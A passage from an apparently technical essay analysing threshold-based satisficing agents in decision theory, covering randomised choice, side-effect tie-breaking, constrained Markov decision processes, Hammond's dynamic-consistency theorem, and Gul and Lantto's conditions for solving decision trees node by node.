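The slice is a face only in special cases. If all options are acceptable, or none is, the agent is indifferent over the whole triangle. If some are acceptable but none is worth more than 5, any chance of getting an option worth less than 5 brings the expected value below 5, so the slice is the face spanned by the options worth 5.

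If the agent adopted the well-supported rule, accepting a mixture only if every option in it is acceptable, the acceptable mixtures would form a face, but the agent would treat identical lotteries differently. Suppose a menu lists "10 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0" as a single gamble, which is acceptable because its expected utility is 5. A fair coin toss between a sure 10 and a sure 0 gives the same chances of the same outcomes, but the agent would reject it under the new rule because the sure 0 is unacceptable. Every theorem considered so far assumes preferences over lotteries, which the agent would no longer have.

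### Something has to break the ties

How the agent chooses among several acceptable options can matter more than the threshold itself.

If a satisficer breaks ties by expected utility, it becomes a maximiser, because it chooses the option with the highest expected utility whether or not any option is acceptable. The threshold then no longer affects its choices, so strict betweenness and independence both hold again.

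If the agent picks at random among acceptable options, the threshold still affects its choices. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that choosing this way may itself be a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way. But the agent's behaviour depends on which mixtures are available. Offered a sure 10 or a sure 0, it takes the 10. If a fair coin toss between the two is added, it chooses the 10 or the coin toss with equal probability, so it ends up with 0 a quarter of the time. The agent does not rank this as worse, because an expected utility of 7.5 is still acceptable.

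### A second criterion can make mixing strictly better

Designers might want the agent to break ties by something other than utility, such as how much it disturbs its surroundings. Suppose it ranks lotteries first by whether they are acceptable and then by their expected side effect, where less is better. Consider two options:

- p has utility 10 and a side effect of 8.
- q has utility 0 and a side effect of 0.

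The agent prefers p to q, since only p is acceptable. A fair coin toss between them has an expected utility of 5, which is acceptable, and an expected side effect of 4. The agent therefore prefers the coin toss to both p and q. The plain threshold agent could never have this strict preference for randomising.

It also gives the bad option as much weight as it can, whereas the plain threshold agent only tolerates that option. A weight of w on q gives an expected side effect of 8(1 − w), which falls as w rises, so the agent raises w to 1/2, the limit from the weight formula.

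The same result holds more generally. Suppose the acceptable option with the smallest side effect is worth more than 5, and some unacceptable option has a smaller side effect. Then choosing the unacceptable option with a small enough probability always lowers the expected side effect while keeping the expected value above 5. Such menus should be common, because doing nothing often achieves little but also has little side effect.

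This agent violates strict betweenness but satisfies the indifference form, so it appears to contradict Agranov and Ortoleva's remark that a strict preference for randomising violates betweenness. The indifference form holds because two lotteries tie only if they are both acceptable or both unacceptable and have the same expected side effect, and all their mixtures then share these features.

The indifference form needs continuity to rule out a preference for randomising. Suppose an agent prefers a mixture m of p and q to p, and p to q. If its preferences are continuous, some mixture of m and q ties with p. Since m lies between that mixture and p, betweenness makes m tie with p too, which contradicts the agent's preference for m over p. For the side-effect agent, no mixture of m and q ties with p. It ranks every mixture of p and q with up to half its weight on q above p, and every mixture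 with more than half below p.

Mixing tied lotteries can be harmful if the agent instead breaks ties by choosing the lottery with the lower variance in utility. A sure 10 and a sure 6 are both acceptable and both have a variance of 0, so they tie. A fair coin toss between them has a variance of 4, so it is worse than either, and even the indifference form of betweenness fails. An agent that cares about the worst possible side effect rather than the expected one gains nothing from the coin toss between p and q, because a side effect of 8 is still possible.

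A second threshold can also make randomisation necessary. Suppose a lottery is acceptable only if its expected utility is at least 5 and its expected side effect is at most 4. Then p fails on side effects and q fails on utility, but a fair coin toss between them meets both thresholds.

Dima and colleagues design agents with goals of this kind. The user specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals for one or more quantities, and the agent plans so that its expected totals fall within the set. With one quantity, the agent picks an action freely and, if necessary, mixes it with a "counteracting" action that brings the expected total back into the acceptable range. It gives the free action the highest probability the goal allows. For example, in a single choice with a target of at least 5, a free action worth 0 and a counteracting action worth 10, the free action gets a probability of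 50%, as in the weight formula.

The free choice leaves room for criteria such as avoiding side effects, but Dima and colleagues advise against letting the agent minimise any of them, because optimising a criterion can have unintended consequences. The side-effect agent above, for example, no longer maximises utility, but it reduces its side effects as far as the threshold permits and lowers its expected utility all the way to 5. Dima and colleagues propose combining several criteria into a score and making actions with worse scores less likely.

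### Randomised policies under constraints

Engineers have long faced the same problem. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves through states, and its action in each one determines its reward and the chances of reaching other states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in a constrained process it must keep some average or expected cost within a limit. In *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) analysed how to maximise average reward under a hard limit on average cost.

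The side-effect agent solves the same problem in reverse, minimising a cost while keeping a value above a threshold. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) uses this reversed form as a step towards solving the original.

Some deterministic policy is always optimal when there is no constraint, but this may not hold when there is one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, where only the immediate step counts. The agent has a main reward and a second reward whose expected value must be at least 0. In the right state, the agent stays put and earns 1 on both rewards. In the left state, staying earns 0 on both, while moving right earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second.

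Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. If it always moves, the expected second reward is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, which breaks the constraint. If it never moves, it meets the constraint, but its expected main reward is only 0.2. Moving with probability 1/4 brings the expected second reward to exactly 0 and doubles the expected main reward to 0.4.

Folding the constraint into a single reward does not recover the randomised policy, because no exchange rate between the two quantities makes a maximiser strictly prefer randomising. The post explains why, and the side-effect example shows the same thing. Suppose the agent maximises λ times utility minus the side effect. Then q scores 0 and p scores 10λ − 8. If λ is below 0.8, the agent picks q, which is unacceptable. If λ is above 0.8, it picks p. At exactly 0.8 the options tie, so every mixture of them ties too, and the agent has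 no reason to choose the fair coin toss over any other mixture.

However, little randomisation is necessary. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits on average cost, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and every deterministic policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* has a similar result for discounted rewards, using policies whose total randomisation along any path is limited by the number of constraints.

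In a single choice with one threshold, this means mixing at most two options. If we plot each option as a point, with its utility on one axis and its side effect on the other, the mixtures fill the polygon around these points. The smallest side effect for a utility of at least 5 is at a corner or on an edge between two corners. For example, if we add an option r with utility 6 and side effect 4 to the menu of p and q, the best mixture puts 5/6 on r, 1/6 on q and nothing on p, for a utility of 5 and a side effect of about 3.3.

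Even one coin toss may be unwelcome. McMahan argues that automated systems should be predictable, and gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. But in the choice between p and q, an agent limited to deterministic policies must accept a side effect of 8 instead of 4. Planning is also harder, because linear programming finds the best randomised policy efficiently, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. McMahan's algorithm finds near-optimal deterministic policies in polynomial time.

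If the choice recurs, the agent can sometimes take turns instead of tossing a coin. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies* shows that a round-robin policy is optimal when there is a single limit on average cost. An agent choosing between p and q every day could alternate between them and average a utility of 5 and a side effect of 4. In a one-off choice, it can get those figures only in expectation, by tossing a coin.

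## Changing course partway through a plan

An agent may choose a plan at the start of a decision tree and then want to depart from it at a later node. This never happens to a maximiser, but it can happen to agents that violate independence. In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond used this to argue for expected utility theory. His argument applies to the threshold agent, which violates independence, but the conflicts between that agent's plans and later choices are milder than those of many agents with better-behaved preferences.

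### Hammond's theorem

Gul and Lantto state the theorem using two conditions on behaviour in trees. Consistency requires the agent to have a single complete and transitive preference over lotteries and, in every tree, to follow a plan whose lottery ranks highest under that preference. Consequentialism requires a choice at a node to depend only on what can still happen from there. An agent that satisfies both conditions maximises expected utility if its preference over lotteries is continuous and strictly monotone.

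The main step compares two trees. In the first, the agent chooses between p and q. In the second, it reaches the same choice with probability a and otherwise gets r.

1. Suppose p is at least as good as q, so the agent is willing to choose p in the first tree.
2. By consequentialism, it is also willing to choose p if it reaches the choice in the second tree.
3. By consistency, the plan of choosing p is therefore one of the best plans in the second tree.
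4. That plan gives the lottery ap + (1 − a)r, and the plan of choosing q gives aq + (1 − a)r. The first mixture is therefore at least as good as the second, which is what independence requires.

Continuity then leads from independence to expected utility, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and monotonicity makes larger prizes more valuable.

The threshold agent is not strictly monotone, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. But the four steps use neither monotonicity nor continuity, so they still apply. Since the agent violates independence, it must violate either consistency or consequentialism.

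Hammond's original version has the same structure. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, summarises it as a theorem about rules that permit one or more options at each node of every finite tree. The rule must permit exactly the same options at a node if the tree is cut down to the part that still lies ahead. Hammond calls this requirement consistency, although it plays the same role as Gul and Lantto's consequentialism. Continuity is again a separate premise and is not needed to derive independence.

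In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) gives a reason for an agent to treat the rest of the tree as a fresh problem. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. The man then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond treats adding the radio as a mistake the man could have foreseen, and proves that only preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence allow an agent to avoid such mistakes in every finite tree.

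The economist Mark Machina objected that consequentialism assumes what it is supposed to prove. An agent that violates independence cares how the branches of a gamble fit together, so it has no reason to ignore a branch just because it did not happen. Gul and Lantto report that Machina regards a risk the agent bore but that did not materialise as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not irrelevant.

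Machina's examples often involve feelings such as disappointment, but the same issue arises for the threshold agent without any such feelings. If a fair coin pays 0 on tails, the agent needs 10 on heads to average 5. Under consequentialism, it ignores the 0 once the coin lands heads, so a sure 5 is then enough.

### The possible conflicts

Suppose the agent applies its threshold of 5 afresh at every node, counting only what can still happen from there. It then satisfies consequentialism, so its choices must sometimes conflict with its plans. Hammond and Zank divide the premises of such arguments into dynamic consistency, separability and reduction. This agent violates dynamic consistency but satisfies the other two. It satisfies reduction because it judges a plan by the lottery the plan produces, and separability because it treats the rest of a tree as a problem of its own.

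An agent's plan may differ from an alternative only from some node onwards, where the plan gives lottery p and the alternative gives lottery q. The agent can compare p and q at the start, when each is part of a larger lottery, or at the node, when the rest of that larger lottery is no longer possible.

| | Prefers p at the node | Indifferent at the node | Prefers q at the node |
|---|---|---|---|
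| **Prefers the plan at the start** | No conflict | Drift | Strict reversal |
| **Indifferent at the start** | No conflict | No conflict | Upward deviation |

Drift and upward deviation both occur, but a strict reversal is impossible. At the start, the agent compares p and q as parts of larger mixtures, and mixing never reverses its strict preferences. A strict reversal is also impossible if the agent updates its threshold before reaching the node, because the maximiser shares the agent's strict preferences at both points and never reverses a plan.

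### Drift

Suppose a fair coin pays 0 on tails, while heads lets the agent choose between 10 and 5. The plan "take 10" has an expected utility of 5 and "take 5" has an expected utility of 2.5, so the agent prefers the first plan at the start. But if the coin lands heads, both options are acceptable and the agent is indifferent. If it then picks at random, it gets 7.5 on average after heads, which lowers the expected utility of the whole tree from 5 to 3.75.

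Drift comes from one of the agent's two violations of independence, in which mixing breaks a tie.

The loss can be much larger. If tails pays −990 and heads offers a choice of 1,000 or 5, the plan to take the 1,000 is still worth exactly 5 at the start. Picking at random at heads lowers the value of the tree to −243.75, and always taking the 5 lowers it to −492.5. Yet at heads the agent has no objection to taking the 5, since a sure 5 is acceptable.

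Drift can also follow bad luck, when the agent gives up rather than settling for too little as it did in the first example. Suppose tails pays 8 and heads offers 3 or 0. "Take 3" is worth 5.5 and "take 0" is worth 4, so the agent starts out preferring the first plan. At heads, both options are below the threshold, so it no longer cares which it gets. If it picks at random, the value of the tree falls to 4.75.

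### Upward deviation

Now suppose tails pays 20 and heads offers a choice between 5 and 0. Both plans are acceptable at the start, since "take 5" is worth 12.5 and "take 0" is worth 10, so the agent might adopt "take 0". If the coin lands heads, it abandons that plan because it now strictly prefers the 5, the only option acceptable on its own. This is the other violation of independence, in which mixing creates a tie.

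The same thing happens when both plans are unacceptable. If tails pays 0 and heads gives a choice between 6 and 4, the plans are worth 3 and 2, so the agent is indifferent between them. Once the coin lands heads, it strictly prefers 6 to 4.

An upward deviation always raises expected utility, because the agent replaces something worth less than 5 with something worth at least 5. It is also no worse by the agent's initial standards, since the agent was indifferent between the two plans at the start. But it could surprise a designer, because an agent that adopted "take 0" for its fewer side effects would drop that plan if the coin landed heads, unless it gave side effects priority over reaching the threshold.

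Drift is the more serious problem because it can turn an acceptable plan into an unacceptable one. A simple remedy is for the agent to keep to its plan unless it strictly prefers something else. In the first example, the agent would then take the 10. Under this rule, it departs from its plan only for something with higher expected utility, so the value of the tree never falls below that of the original plan.

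An agent with this rule no longer satisfies consequentialism. Offered a choice between 10 and 5 on its own, it might take either, but at heads it takes the 10 because of what it would have received at tails. Hammond's theorem implies that the agent has to give up something, but it gives up little here, because the rest of the tree affects only how it chooses between options it ranks equally.

### A betweenness preference that reverses its plans

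Strict reversals can occur even when preferences satisfy all of Dekel's axioms. An example is disappointment aversion, a model that Gul published in 1991. An outcome is disappointing if its utility is no higher than the value of the lottery itself, and disappointing outcomes get extra weight. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, write the value of a lottery as the number V that solves

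V = [Σ p(x)u(x) over outcomes with u(x) > V + (1 + β) × Σ p(x)u(x) over the rest] / [1 + β × the probability of the rest].

The parameter β measures disappointment aversion, and setting it to 0 gives expected utility. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that these preferences are continuous and strictly monotone and satisfy betweenness, which together imply strict betweenness.

Let utility equal money and set β to 1, so that disappointing outcomes count double. A chance c of winning x, with nothing otherwise, is then worth cx/(2 − c). This gives the following values:

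| Lottery | Value |
|---|---|
| 3,000 for sure | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,667 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 429 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 444 |

In a tree built from the first two lotteries, the agent gets nothing with probability 75%, and with probability 25% it chooses between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and planning to take the sure amount gives a 25% chance of 3,000. The agent prefers to gamble when it makes its plan, by 444 to 429. If it reaches the choice, its preference strictly reverses, and it prefers the sure amount by 3,000 to 2,667.

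The reversal occurs because the agent's utilities depend on how well off it is. In the implicit representation with β = 1, a prize above V counts as the midpoint between the prize and V. When V is 3,000, the 4,000 prize counts as 3,500, so the 3,000 prize is worth about 86% as much, and the agent prefers it to an 80% chance of 4,000. When V is 444, the 4,000 prize counts as 2,222 and the 3,000 prize as 1,722, about 78% as much, so the agent prefers the gamble.

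For a threshold agent with linear utility, 3,000 is always worth 75% as much as 4,000, but whether it prefers the gamble depends on its threshold. With a threshold of 775, it prefers the gamble when it makes its plan (800 against 750) but is indifferent when it reaches the choice, so it may depart from the plan. With a threshold of 3,100, it is indifferent at the start and prefers the gamble later (3,200 against 3,000). No threshold makes it strictly prefer the sure 3,000 at either point.

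Betweenness therefore does not prevent strict reversals, even combined with continuity and strict monotonicity. The threshold agent avoids them because all its strict preferences come from a single utility function that stays the same throughout the tree.

### Can an agent safely drop independence?

By Hammond's theorem, dynamic consistency and consequentialism together imply independence, so an agent that violates independence must give up at least one of them, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Kendiukhov (2026) argues in *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post, that the agent should give up consequentialism, and thinks that dynamic consistency is enough to protect it from exploitation. An exploiter needs the agent to change its mind midway, and an agent that sticks to its plan will refuse.

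The post describes two ways to do without independence. A resolute chooser, a concept Kendiukhov takes from the philosopher Edward McClennen, picks the best plan for the whole tree and carries it out without re-evaluating. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at later nodes and considers only plans that it will follow. In the disappointment-aversion example, a resolute chooser would gamble as planned. A sophisticated chooser would foresee that it will take the 3,000, so it would settle for a lottery worth 429 instead of 444.

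Kendiukhov originally claimed that both kinds of chooser are immune to money pumps, which are series of choices that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that sophisticated choosers are not immune. They cannot rely on themselves to follow the best plan, so they sometimes have to settle for one that is worse by their own initial standards, which can include paying for something they could have had for free. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note to the post.

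Thornley also objected to resolute choice, citing Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends independence and has a chapter against resoluteness. If a resolute chooser still has its original preferences when the time comes to carry out the plan, it acts against what it currently prefers, which seems irrational. If its preferences have changed to fit the plan, it may be safe, but this does not vindicate its original preferences.

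Kendiukhov replied that an agent can have preferences over whole trajectories, which stay the same at every node. The main example is an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth. A commenter pointed out that a maximiser also sticks to its plans, so doing so does not distinguish the two agents. To show that the agent gives up consequentialism, Kendiukhov would need a case where it follows the plan even though it would choose something else if it evaluated the remaining options afresh. Another commenter doubted that the agent violates independence, since maximising the expected logarithm of wealth seems to produce the same choices. Kendiukhov disagreed, arguing that the two criteria lead to different choices when gains add up instead of compounding.

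The disappointment-averse agent provides the kind of case the first commenter asked for. If it resolutely takes the gamble, it turns down a sure 3,000 that it prefers at that moment, so Thornley's objection fully applies. The same commenter argued that an agent that gives up consequentialism passes over an available option that would satisfy its preferences better. This seems right about the disappointment-averse agent at the moment of choice, but by the standards it had at the start, taking the 3,000 is the mistake.

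Both objections are weak against the threshold agent. To prevent drift, it only has to follow its plan when it is indifferent, so it never acts against a current preference or passes over an option it ranks higher. To prevent an upward deviation, it would have to act against its preferences, but it doesn't need to prevent one, because both plans were equally good at the start.

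## Solving a decision tree one node at a time

An agent has to find a plan before it can stick to one. If a chance event leads to one of ten nodes with two options each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. A maximiser can find the best one by picking the better option at each node separately, without comparing all 1,024.

Gul and Lantto proved that, among agents with continuous and strictly monotone preferences, exactly those that satisfy betweenness can solve a decision tree one node at a time. The threshold agent satisfies betweenness, but it can end up with the worst plan in the tree if it chooses at each node separately.

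### Three conditions equivalent to betweenness

Gul and Lantto show that betweenness is equivalent to each of three conditions on behaviour in two-stage decision trees, where a chance event separates an initial choice from a later one. The approach extends to longer trees. Their theorem concerns agents that rank plans by the lotteries they produce and regard every top-ranked plan as optimal. For the threshold agent, the optimal plans are the acceptable ones, or all plans if none is acceptable.

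Dynamic programming solvability means that if two optimal plans start with the same move, any combination of their later choices is also optimal. In Gul and Lantto's example, a commuter considers it optimal either to drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or to take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Driving if it rains and walking if it is sunny must then be optimal too. Otherwise the right choice for rain would depend on the choice for sunshine, and the commuter could not make the two choices separately.

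Weak consequentialism applies only to nodes where every option was also available at the start. Suppose an optimal plan leads to such a node, and one of the options there was optimal for the whole tree. Then switching to that option at the node must also give an optimal plan. The condition is a response to Machina's point that disappointment or elation on the way to a node could reasonably affect a choice. At such a node, the agent has no reason to be disappointed, because an optimal option is still available, and no reason to be elated, because none of the options are new.

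Status-quo-dependent expected utility lets the agent use a different utility function in each tree. Within a tree, the optimal plans must be exactly those that maximise the expected value of that tree's utility function. Gul and Lantto based the idea on evidence that people's attitudes to risk change with the level of wealth they are used to.

The disappointment-averse agent from the previous section can solve the later node separately and still follow its best plan, which is to choose the gamble, as long as it uses the utilities for the value of the whole tree. If it treated the node as a new tree, it would use different utilities and take the sure 3,000.

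Decision analysts usually fold back a tree by replacing each node with a fixed value, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. Sarin and Wakker (1994) show in *Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* that this method implies independence if the agent also doesn't care about the order of consecutive chance events. Gul and Lantto's condition is weaker because it only requires choices to be separable within a given tree.

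An agent with tree-specific utilities seems to need to know the value of the best plan before it can look for that plan. Gul and Lantto avoid this problem with a search procedure for any finite set of lotteries. The agent guesses a value halfway between the worst and best outcomes and evaluates every lottery with the utilities for that value. If some lotteries are at least as good as the guess, it discards the others and guesses higher. If none are, it guesses lower. With payoffs from 0 to 10, ten rounds leave only lotteries within about 0.01 of the best, measured by the sure payoffs the agent finds equally good. An agent with a threshold of 5 needs only the first round, which identifies the lotteries worth at least 5.

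### The threshold agent fails all three

Suppose a fair coin leads to one of two nodes, and each offers a choice between 10 and 0. With a threshold of 5, three of the four plans are acceptable:

| Choice after heads | Choice after tails | Expected utility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | acceptable |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | acceptable |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | acceptable |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | unacceptable |

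The plans (10, 0) and (0, 10) are both optimal for the agent. But combining the heads choice from (0, 10) with the tails choice from (10, 0) gives (0, 0), which is unacceptable, so dynamic programming solvability fails.

The same tree rules out a status-quo-dependent utility function. If some function u made both (10, 10) and (10, 0) optimal, they would have the same expectation, so

u(10) = ½u(10) + ½u(0).

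This implies u(10) = u(0), which would make (0, 0) optimal as well. No utility function makes exactly the three acceptable plans optimal.

This also limits how the agent can record its solution. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence*, distinguish between a list of whole plans and a list of the options permitted at each node. An agent with a list of permitted options can wait until it reaches a node before choosing. But each option in the coin tree belongs to some acceptable plan, so this list would have to include all of them. Since it would then permit (0, 0), the threshold agent has to keep track of whole plans instead.

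Weak consequentialism fails. Suppose the agent can take a sure 10, a sure 5 or the coin toss from the first example of drift, where tails pays 0 and heads leads to a choice between 10 and 5. Tossing the coin and then taking the 10 is acceptable, as before. The 10 and the 5 offered after heads were both available at the start, when the sure 5 was acceptable. Weak consequentialism therefore requires "toss, then take the 5" to be acceptable too, but its expected value is only 2.5, which is below the threshold.

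Gul and Lantto suspect that arguments for violating weak consequentialism are really about fairness. They have in mind Machina's example of a mother who must decide which child gets an indivisible treat. Fairness plays no part in the threshold agent's coin toss.

### Where the proof breaks

The threshold agent violates only one premise of the theorem. What Gul and Lantto call continuity is the three-lottery Archimedean condition, which the agent satisfies vacuously. The premise it violates is strict monotonicity, which the appendix uses to get from the indifference form of betweenness to the strict form. (Gul and Lantto attribute this step to a "Theorem 1" in Dekel's 1986 paper. Dekel has no theorem of that name, but Segal's later result fills the gap.)

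Here is the proof that betweenness implies weak consequentialism, using the tree with the sure 10, the sure 5 and the coin toss.

1. The plan "toss, then take the 10" gives an even mixture of 10 and 0. It is optimal, so it ties with the sure 5, which is also optimal.
2. The 10 is no better than the sure 5, since it was available at the start and the sure 5 was optimal then.
3. If the 0 were worse than the sure 5, strict betweenness would make the mixture worse than the sure 5 too, contradicting step 1. So the 0 is at least as good as the sure 5.
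4. An even mixture of 5 and 0 is therefore at least as good as the sure 5, which makes "toss, then take the 5" optimal.

The threshold agent satisfies the first two steps. It fails step 3, because the 0 is worse than the sure 5 but the mixture of 10 and 0 is not.

Gul and Lantto's proof of dynamic programming solvability relies on Dekel's representation, which the threshold agent lacks. A more direct argument shows what goes wrong. Each recombination of two optimal plans with the same first move has a mirror image, which uses the other plan's choice at every node. In the coin tree, the two recombinations of (10, 0) and (0, 10) are (0, 0) and (10, 10).

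If the agent tosses another fair coin to decide which of the two original plans to follow, it has an even chance of making either plan's choice at every node. A toss between the two recombinations has the same effect, so the two tosses are the same lottery. By betweenness, the toss between the original plans is exactly as good as those plans, so the toss between the recombinations is also as good as an optimal plan. Neither recombination can be better than optimal, and if either were worse, strict betweenness would make the toss between them worse than optimal. Both recombinations are therefore optimal.

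For the threshold agent, the argument works until its last use of strict betweenness. One coin toss averages 5 and 5 and the other averages 10 and 0, so both are worth 5. The agent ranks (10, 10) no higher than the original plans, but the extra utility of (10, 10) still makes up for (0, 0) in the average.

A weaker conclusion still holds. If two plans are acceptable, at least one of their two mirror-image recombinations is too. The recombinations have the same average value as the original plans, which is at least 5, so they cannot both be worth less than 5.

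### How much recombining can cost

Let M be the expected utility of the best plan in a tree that starts with a chance event. At each node, any other plan loses the gap in expected utility between its choice and the best plan's, multiplied by the chance of reaching the node. A plan is acceptable if its losses add up to no more than M − t, which we can call the slack.

A recombination of two acceptable plans takes each of its losses from one plan or the other, so it loses at most twice the slack. It therefore falls short of the threshold by at most the slack, M − t. In the coin tree, the slack is 5 and (0, 0) falls short by exactly 5.

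With more plans, the shortfall can be larger. Suppose there are ten equally likely nodes, each offering 10 or 0, and the threshold is 9. A plan that takes the 0 at any one node and the 10 at the others has an expected utility of 9, so it is acceptable. If the agent settles each node separately and takes the 0 wherever some acceptable plan does, it ends up with 0 everywhere. Setting the threshold at 90% of the best attainable value does not prevent this, because the agent still uses the same slack of 1 at every node.

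### Thresholds that satisfy the three conditions

In a given tree, the three conditions can fail only if the threshold lies strictly between m and M, the lowest and highest expected utilities that a plan can attain.

- If t ≤ m, every plan is acceptable, and if t > M, none is. In both cases the agent is indifferent between all plans, so all of them are optimal. Recombining plans, or switching an option at a node, just gives another optimal plan. A constant utility function makes every plan optimal as well.
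- If t = M, the acceptable plans are exactly the maximiser's best plans. The maximiser satisfies all three conditions, and these depend only on which plans are optimal, so the threshold agent satisfies them too.

In the remaining case, m < t < M, failure is not guaranteed. If the whole tree is a single choice between a sure 10, a sure 6 and a sure 0, there is nothing to recombine, and a utility function with u(10) = u(6) > u(0) makes exactly the acceptable options optimal.

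### Folding back values or verdicts

The threshold agent can still solve any tree one node at a time if it folds back expected utilities. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) has a small example. With probability 0.5, the agent chooses between a 60% chance of 2 and a sure 1. Otherwise, it gets a 40% chance of 3. At the choice node, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.2, which beats the sure 1. The other branch is also worth 1.2, so the whole tree is worth 1.2. A plan to take the sure 1 would be worth 1.1.

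The value at the start of the tree is the highest expected utility any plan can attain. If it reaches the threshold, the agent has found an acceptable plan; otherwise none exists.

This method finds the maximiser's plan, which may not be what a designer wants from an agent with limited ambitions. But once the agent knows the value of the tree, it can work out how much expected value it can give up and still meet its threshold. With a threshold of 1.1, this slack is 0.1. Taking the sure 1 loses 0.2 half the time, an expected loss of 0.1, so that plan is also acceptable.

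Folding back verdicts is unreliable because a verdict doesn't record how far an option is above or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a gamble gives an even chance of an acceptable and an unacceptable outcome. The gamble is worth 5 if the outcomes are 10 and 0, which meets the threshold, but only 2.5 if they are 5 and 0.

Suppose the agent must choose between a sure 4 and a coin toss that gives 1 on tails and a choice between 9 and 6 on heads. Both options at heads are acceptable on their own, so an agent that considers only whether each option is acceptable might settle on the 6. The coin toss would then have an expected value of 3.5, and the agent would be indifferent between it and the sure 4, since both are unacceptable. The agent would miss the plan to toss the coin and take the 9 on heads, which has an expected value of 5.

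Huntley and Troffaes study a more careful procedure that folds back sets of plans. Starting from the end of the tree, the agent keeps every plan that is optimal at each node. It then combines these plans, discards any combinations that are not optimal one step earlier, and repeats until it reaches the start. They prove that this procedure finds exactly the optimal plans in every tree if and only if the agent's choice rule has four properties.

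The threshold agent has three of the four properties. Two concern adding or removing options, and any agent with complete and transitive preferences has both. The third requires the agent to treat plans alike at a node if they have the same consequences from there on. The agent lacks the fourth, which requires a plan that is optimal for the whole tree to be optimal for the part that lies ahead as well. In the example with a threshold of 1.1, taking the sure 1 is acceptable for the whole tree, but only the gamble is acceptable at the node. Solving the tree one node at a time therefore discards an acceptable plan.

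It never discards all of them, though. The maximiser's plan survives every round because it has the highest expected utility at each node, which makes it optimal there for the threshold agent too. If that plan is acceptable, the last round removes any unacceptable plans that are left. So whenever an acceptable plan exists, the procedure returns at least one and no unacceptable ones. But the sets can be large. If ten nodes have two acceptable options each, the agent may have to compare all 1,024 combinations at the start of the tree.

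An agent can have incomplete preferences and still fold back sets of plans without losing any. Huntley and Troffaes describe an agent that rejects an option only if some other option is better whatever happens. This rule leaves many pairs of options unranked, but the agent has all four properties.

### Improving a plan one node at a time

Another shortcut is to start with any plan, change the choice at one node if this improves the plan as a whole, and continue until no single change helps. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, study when this leads to an optimal plan. In their example, an investor will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after an election, and ranks the four plans as follows:

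1. Wind farm whoever wins.
2. Reactor if the Republican wins, wind farm if the Democrat wins.
3. Reactor whoever wins.
4. Wind farm if the Republican wins, reactor if the Democrat wins.

After a Republican win, the investor prefers to build whatever they plan to build after a Democratic win, whether that is the wind farm or the reactor. This dependence violates the version of independence that Grant and colleagues consider. But changing one choice at a time still leads to the best plan from any starting point, since each of the other three plans has a single change that improves it.

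Decomposability guarantees this. Grant, Kajii and Polak (2000) introduced the condition in *Decomposable Choice under Uncertainty* and showed that it is almost equivalent to dynamic programming solvability. Suppose a plan is at least as good as the one we get by changing its choices in some event, and at least as good as the one we get by changing its choices outside that event. Decomposability then requires the original plan to be at least as good as the plan with both changes.

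With ten nodes and two options at each, the agent can confirm that a plan is optimal by checking ten single-node changes instead of 1,023 other plans. Grant and colleagues show that for a broad class of continuous and monotone preferences, decomposability is equivalent to the form of betweenness that Gorno and Rivello use. The threshold agent satisfies this form of betweenness but violates decomposability. The equivalence does not apply to it because its preferences are neither monotone nor continuous in the required sense.

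Suppose a fair coin leads to two nodes that each offer 8 or 0, and the agent starts with the plan (0, 0). Changing either choice to 8 raises the plan's value from 0 to 4. This is below the threshold of 5, so the agent does not count it as an improvement, and the search stops. The agent is left with the worst plan in the tree, even though (8, 8) is worth 8. It would reach (8, 8) if it accepted any change that raised expected utility.

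The search gets stuck at (0, 0) whenever the threshold is above 4 and at most 8. This includes a threshold of exactly 8, where the agent satisfies all three of Gul and Lantto's conditions in this tree. If the threshold is above 0 and at most 4, a single change makes the plan acceptable. But (8, 0) and (0, 8) are then both acceptable while (0, 0) is not, so recombining plans is unsafe. Any threshold above 0 and at most 8 therefore rules out one of the two shortcuts.

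The threshold agent satisfies a version of decomposability for strict preferences, which Grant, Roorda and Yang (2025) use in *Expected balanced uncertain utility*. Under this version, if each of two changes would improve a plan on its own, making both must improve it too. For the threshold agent, a change improves a plan only if it raises the plan's value from below t to at least t. If the original value is b, each change therefore adds at least t − b. Since the changes affect different branches, their gains add up, and making both gives at least b + 2(t − b) = 2t − b, which is more than t because b is below t. Similarly, if each change alone would make an acceptable plan unacceptable, so would both together.

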